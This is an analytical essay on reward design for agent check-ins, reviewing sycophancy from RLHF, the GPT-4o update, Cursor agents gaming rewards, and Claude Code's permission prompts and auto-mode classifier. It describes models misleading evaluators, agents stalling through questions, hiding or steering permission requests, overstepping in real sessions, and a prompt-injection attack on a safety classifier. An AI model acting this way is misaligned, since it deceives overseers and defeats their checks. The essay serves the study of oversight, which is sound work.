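None of these results rules out every bonus. They mostly concern a bonus that the agent can collect at any step, without limit, whether or not it has a reason to ask. A designer could cap the number of requests that earn the bonus. If the agent earned it for at most 20 requests in 1,000 steps, lost reward for any more, and always asked about the dangerous step, each request would again have a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the person should look.

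The cap limits how often the agent asks but doesn't make it ask at the right time. If it chose its 20 steps at random, each request would have only a 0.1% chance of being about a dangerous step. The agent doesn't have to be very good at recognising danger to do better than that. Its requests are worth reading if they include the dangerous step more than 4% of the time, which is twice as often as chance. But if the agent were only that good, the person would still never hear about most of the dangers.

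A cap on requests per task also fails when most tasks are harmless, because the agent still makes all 20 requests on each one. If one task in 50 contains a dangerous step, the person sees 1,000 requests for each dangerous one, the same as with the unlimited bonus. With these numbers, the cap keeps the person looking at the requests only if more than one task in 25 contains a dangerous step.

A conditional bonus deals with this more directly by rewarding only requests that were needed, as HiL-Bench and CIGAsk do for clarifying questions. For permission requests, the designer could give the bonus only when the person reviews the request and changes or stops the action, and penalize every other request. An agent that asked at every step would lose reward on nearly all its requests, and would get no bonuses once the person stopped reviewing them.

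This gives the agent a reason to make requests worth reading, but it also makes refusals valuable to the agent. *The Oversight Game* fixes the part of the agent that proposes actions, so that part can't learn to exploit this. An agent that learned to choose its actions under the same reward could propose something dangerous, ask about it, and collect the bonus when the person said no.

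## Models trained on human approval

Developers have rewarded language models for human approval on a far larger scale than for asking questions. Most of these models were chatbots, which wrote answers for people to rate and did not ask permission. But their reward depended on how a person responded, so their behavior is the best available evidence of what an agent would learn if it were rewarded when people approved its requests.

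### How ratings become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, because having people rate every answer during training would be too expensive. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. False answers score badly only if they resemble answers that raters disliked.

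Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. In the idealised form of the training, the probability of each answer $y$ becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose the model initially agrees with a user's false belief one time in three, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. If the answers differ in no other way, the standard reward model scores agreement higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $1.5^\beta$. Strong training can therefore turn a mild rater bias into near-certain agreement. The trained model agrees 43% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 79%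 when it is 5 and 97% when it is 10.

The effect is small if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training. But strong training can favour agreement even when corrections score better on average, because a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two small models, now several generations old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve the problems it was given.

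The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students as evaluators. The readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from a model before or after training. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one on a reward model that imitated judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences.

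| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness for the second row. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues concluded that the trained models' errors had become harder to catch with the checks people usually make.

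The evaluators were still trying. They earned more for correct judgments, and those assessing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so an employer measuring their effort would have seen a small improvement.

The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem instead of using human ratings. They chose this reward after a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, and it predicted human judgments almost as well as one person's judgments predicted another's. Strictly speaking, though, the result shows what happens when developers reward a model for passing simple tests rather than for earning human approval.

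### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later raised serious criticisms of the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it anyway, so training could reward little except sounding plausible.

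Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may have depended on the old model or the prompts as well as the missing text.

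Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often have limited information too. That is a weak defence of their claim to have tested a standard training process, since a developer would normally want to give the reward model the material a question is about. But the critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and the cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems. The programming result is therefore more credible than the reading results.

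The flawed experiment may be a better guide to check-ins than the corrected one, because someone who approves an agent's database command often hasn't seen the database and has to judge by the agent's description. An agent rewarded for that approval is in much the same position as a model whose reward model never saw the passage.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

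### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea.

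OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

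This was the company's early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and identified differences that could also have encouraged flattery. The ratings are a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change they explain.

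OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the positive user data. Approval was therefore part of both the reward and the evidence that the training had worked, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

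VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users. OpenAI concluded by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback.

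### What an agent would learn from approvals

An agent rewarded for approvals could learn to get them without intending to deceive or knowing why its requests succeed. Suppose it sometimes describes an action as "tidy up the build folder" and sometimes as "permanently delete 212 files". Both descriptions are true. If people approve the first more often, training makes that wording more common. Training would also favour requests that arrive when the reviewer is busy, or after a long run of harmless ones, if people approve those more often.

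A model trained on human approval could also learn which requests to leave out. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Under this reward, showing a suggestion is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. HiL-Bench's per-question rewards have the same 3-to-1 ratio and therefore the same threshold.

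The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) but were interrupted less often.

Learning to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject is a good result for autocomplete, because a suggestion that never appears does no harm. The same reward would be dangerous for permission requests. The agent would learn to stop making the requests least likely to be approved, which are the ones where asking matters most. It might then drop those actions or carry them out without asking, and a reward that counts only responses to requests would be zero in both cases.

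An agent can also use check-ins to avoid a bad score. Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to its work, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers wanted it to ask when an instruction was ambiguous, but the original reward gave it no reason to stop asking and start work. When they noticed that it was editing less, they changed the reward function to stabilize its behavior.

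This is probably the clearest published case of a commercial agent gaming its check-ins. The reward included no bonus for questions like the one in HiL-Bench, but the agent could still game it by asking questions because, unlike edits, they couldn't lower the reward. Users might have seen these questions as welcome caution.

### Rating after the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask people for a rating once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping chatbots that could see the details of every product, while the customer had to ask for them. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met their needs. During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcome.

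The researchers then tried both chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation twice on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a shop that looked only at those couldn't have told which chatbot was misleading its customers, but their later ratings clearly differed. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of imitated judgments, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

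This can help even if the simulated outcomes are imperfect. In Liang and colleagues' design, the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by making the customer too optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that the effects of a long task with many stages would still be hard to simulate.

For check-ins, the bigger problem is that many outcomes are missing or misleading. People in the shopping study who bought nothing had no new information when they gave their second rating. Likewise, when a human refuses a request, no outcome shows whether the refusal was necessary. Harm may also appear after the rating, or only by chance. If an action had a 1% chance of deleting important data, an agent rewarded for good outcomes would still usually be rewarded for taking it without asking.

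Companies already use rough versions of this remedy. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began counting how many accepted characters programmers kept. Getting code kept is harder than getting it quickly accepted, but code can also survive because nobody looks at it again. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But users could stay satisfied with harmful advice for years if they never traced the harm back to the model.

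### Giving reviewers independent information

Reviewers can also get information that the agent didn't write. For instance, before someone approves a deletion, a separate program could list the files it would delete. The agent would then gain less from a favourable description, because the reviewer could compare the description with the list.

The failed replication offers some evidence that an informed judge helps. With the newer model and prompts, accuracy was near chance when the passage was missing or cut short, and reached 72% when the judge and the model being trained both had the full passage. Because both had it, the result doesn't isolate the benefit of informing the judge.

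Making information available to people doesn't guarantee good oversight. Wen and colleagues gave readers 3 minutes with passages of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading a whole passage in that time would have required more than 1,200 words a minute, so readers could only check parts of it. OpenAI had a second opinion from its expert testers but overruled it.

Reviewers are more likely to read a short list of the agent's changes, but what the list includes affects what the agent learns from their approval. If the list shows deleted files but leaves out changed permissions, reviewers will approve harmful permission changes more often than harmful deletions, and training will favour the permission changes. It would help to vary the information reviewers see and to prevent the agent from writing to the logs that information comes from.

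### Rewarding corrections

A designer could instead reward a correction as much as an approval, so that the agent has no reason to steer the reviewer towards "yes". Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Its weakness is that the agent is rewarded for any reply, even to a trivial request. Rewarding only corrections would stop the trivial requests, but the agent could then plant mistakes for the reviewer to correct. A bonus for refused requests would create the same problem.

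To compare the options, suppose an agent's task involves five real decisions and the agent is about to get one wrong. It earns a reward of 1 for each reply that counts, or 5 if the task has turned out well by the time someone rates it.

| What the agent does | Approvals | Approvals and corrections | Corrections only | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about all five decisions; the reviewer corrects one | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
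| Asks 20 trivial questions and hides the bad decision, which causes harm | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Plants four more mistakes; the reviewer corrects all five | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks nothing, and the bad decision does no harm in time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

None of these rewards ranks the first agent above all the others. The outcome reward comes closest because it gives nothing to the agent that causes visible harm. But it doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one, or from one that wastes the reviewer's time with planted mistakes.

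A penalty for each mistake the reviewer finds can't discourage planted mistakes while still rewarding the agent for revealing honest ones, because the reviewer's correction looks the same in both cases. If the penalty is smaller than the reward for a correction, the agent still gains by planting mistakes. If it is larger, the agent loses reward whenever someone corrects it, so it again has a reason to hide its real mistakes. If the two are equal, the agent gains nothing from a correction.

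The designer needs a separate estimate of how well the agent would have done without help. One way to get it is to have a frozen copy of an earlier version attempt the same task alone, and reward the agent only for doing better than the copy. The agent can't make the copy do worse by planting mistakes. However, the agent would be rewarded for improving by itself as well as for using a correction. That is fine for getting the task done, but it gives the agent no particular reason to ask for help. The score would still have to count the harm a reviewer prevents, which approval can't measure.

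## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Until August 2026, it asked for the programmer's permission by default before most of these actions. The software around the model triggers these prompts, so they don't depend on the model to ask. Like a locomotive alerter, they require a response whether or not the person is paying attention. For Claude Code, Anthropic has measured how often people stop a dangerous request.

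### What the programmer sees

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's original arrangement, now called Manual mode. The agent can read files in its working folders without asking, but it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and the programmer approves or rejects each one. Programmers can also write "allow rules" that let certain commands run without a prompt, or start a session in `bypassPermissions` mode, which removes nearly all prompts.

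A request can be hard to judge from the prompt alone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

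Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Many users had also switched checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had used bypassPermissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions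 bypassed.

### Why the approval rate proves little

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the rate can't show it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost every prompt if almost every command were safe.

Suppose users see a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous, and approve every safe one. The table shows what happens at different catch rates. The two middle rates come from Anthropic's controlled study of people and its classifier.

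| Catch rate | Dangerous requests approved | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 13.6% | 864 | 99.99% |
| 89% | 110 | 99.91% |
| 100% | 0 | 99.90% |

The approval rate changes by a tenth of a percentage point while the number of dangerous actions that go ahead falls from 1,000 to zero. Every rate in the table is above 97%. If dangerous actions are this rare, real users must reject requests mostly for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

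A survey of 203 coding agent users fits that explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the users who rejected most may have changed their settings and no longer be counted. The rejected plans are ambiguous too. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

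Using the approval rate to decide how much to trust an agent would be a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses one practitioner's suggestion to let an agent act alone on a type of task once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. An agent would meet it if its supervisor approved everything without reading it. The book adds a sensible check, which is to withhold that autonomy if people are approving more proposals but also undoing more of the results.

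### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant permission prompts and no prompts. A second language model, called a classifier, reviews Claude's actions in place of the programmer.

As Anthropic described auto mode's original design, read-only tools run without review by the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the programmer can inspect and reverse later. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode still applies narrow allow rules but ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

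The classifier has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, on real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
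| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

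The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. It often finds one, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

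People therefore see far fewer requests, and a larger share of them should deserve attention. Suppose again that 1,000 of a million actions are dangerous. With the March error rates, the classifier would block 830 of them along with about 4,000 harmless ones. A person who reviewed every blocked action would find that about one in six was dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 under Manual mode. But the person would never see the 170 dangerous actions the classifier let through.

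### The study of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

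The testers rejected the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining combinations follow from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
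| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' rejections to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A person who clicks through every prompt therefore adds very little protection, even as a second check alongside the classifier.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Habituation is the obvious explanation, and it fits the laboratory research on complacency. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

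Habituation also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. The setting might explain it, because testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose if something went wrong. Some may have correctly assumed that the test environment was safe. But people who know they're being evaluated might also be more careful than usual. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

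The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, and the classifier might do worse on subtle ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. A classifier can catch 100% of dangerous commands by blocking every command, although the 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode is far from doing that.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. It also chose the commands and the comparison, though the gap is so large that bias in those choices probably doesn't explain all of it. A bigger limitation is that the study compared the classifier only with people responding to prompts as they usually do. It didn't test reviewers who knew that the software would plant dangerous requests and later learned which ones they had missed, as airport screeners do. It also didn't test people who saw only a few prompts, or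 prompts that explained a command's effects. The results are good evidence against the old default, but they don't show how well people could do under a better one.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database, and judged how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

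This comparison covers real projects, where users had something to lose. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, which will make manual review look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

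Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because even without it the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time.

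*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an early version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

### Surveys and experiments from outside Anthropic

Independent researchers have mostly asked people about their habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most participants used several coding agents, and 79% used Claude Code. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Programmers who review code carefully can still approve commands carelessly, and a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

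Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. This could be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

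*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 practitioners say they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Claude Code does this when a tired user chooses the option to stop being asked about a command.

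*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear, with some reports falling into both groups. The reports don't include cases where a prompt prevented the damage, because nobody files a report about those.

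The best independent experiment tested everyday tasks instead of coding. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and passed the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

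| | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who reviewed every action blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but under much easier conditions. Overreach was common, at 39% of actions, the session took about 11 minutes, and each prompt explained the action in plain language. The two studies also measured different things, because some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Even so, the result suggests that people can do much better than Anthropic's testers when requests are few and clear.

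The second group's results are less encouraging for a system that refers doubtful actions to a person. The model referred all 7 overreaching actions, so participants had approved every one that went ahead. They saw fewer prompts, 70% of which concerned overreach, but blocked no more of it than people who saw every prompt. Filtering out safe requests may therefore not be enough to make people more alert.

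Setting rules in advance did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and participants later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company that relied on users' sense of control would not have noticed that setting rules in advance worked less well.

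### Willison's objections

The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, objected to auto mode when it first appeared. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argued that AI-based protections are unreliable because they may respond differently from one time to the next. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on the files and network connections a program can use.

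When Anthropic published its study in August, Willison accepted that repeatedly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker took control. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

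That attack is consistent with the 720 failed attempts in the test, which covered 72 fixed scenarios. The attack shows why a low average miss rate gives limited reassurance against an attacker, who can keep looking for the one method that works and then use it repeatedly. The average is a better guide to accidents, because they don't result from a search for weaknesses.

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from damaging something it needs access to for its job, such as a company's database. Willison's approach works best when the programmer can identify the dangerous access in advance and the agent can do without it.

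### Fewer prompts or better ones

Anthropic's case for auto mode is partly about safety and partly about time. In manual mode, a developer may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work. Vorwerck says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

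Mitchell and colleagues agree that constant approvals tire people out, but conclude that developers should redesign agents to support the people overseeing them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing that work, and so become worse at judging it. Fewer prompts would reduce the fatigue but not the loss of skill.

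Their proposals include:

- asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related changes so that people can review them together
- planting known errors, and giving people a break or retraining when they miss them
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI
- rewarding careful review instead of the volume of work approved

Anthropic's study incidentally shows that planting errors in permission prompts is practical. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They haven't tested their proposals together, so nobody knows whether a redesigned prompt would come close to an 89% catch rate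 on coding commands.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The fall in testers' catch rates over a session partly supports this reply, though it can't show what happens over months.

The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for things that don't need human judgment. They disagree more about how people should use the attention that those checks free up. Consulting people only on larger decisions may not give them real control, even though they reject plans at a high rate. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a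 policy with a coding agent. At four decision points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices. The agent's influence might have been visible if the analysts had recorded their own views first, but the experiment didn't test that.

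Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training on tired reviewers' approvals could create a feedback loop in which agents learn to make requests that get even less scrutiny. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so an agent rewarded for approvals would have earned the reward for most of them.

### Auto mode since August

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow on those plans. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode if they run from a script or use the configuration for handling US health records.

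In every mode, Claude Code still asks about any action the user has marked for approval, and by default it asks before deleting critical folders. Anthropic still recommends that a human review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Those reviewers will see fewer routine requests than before, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they catch problems.
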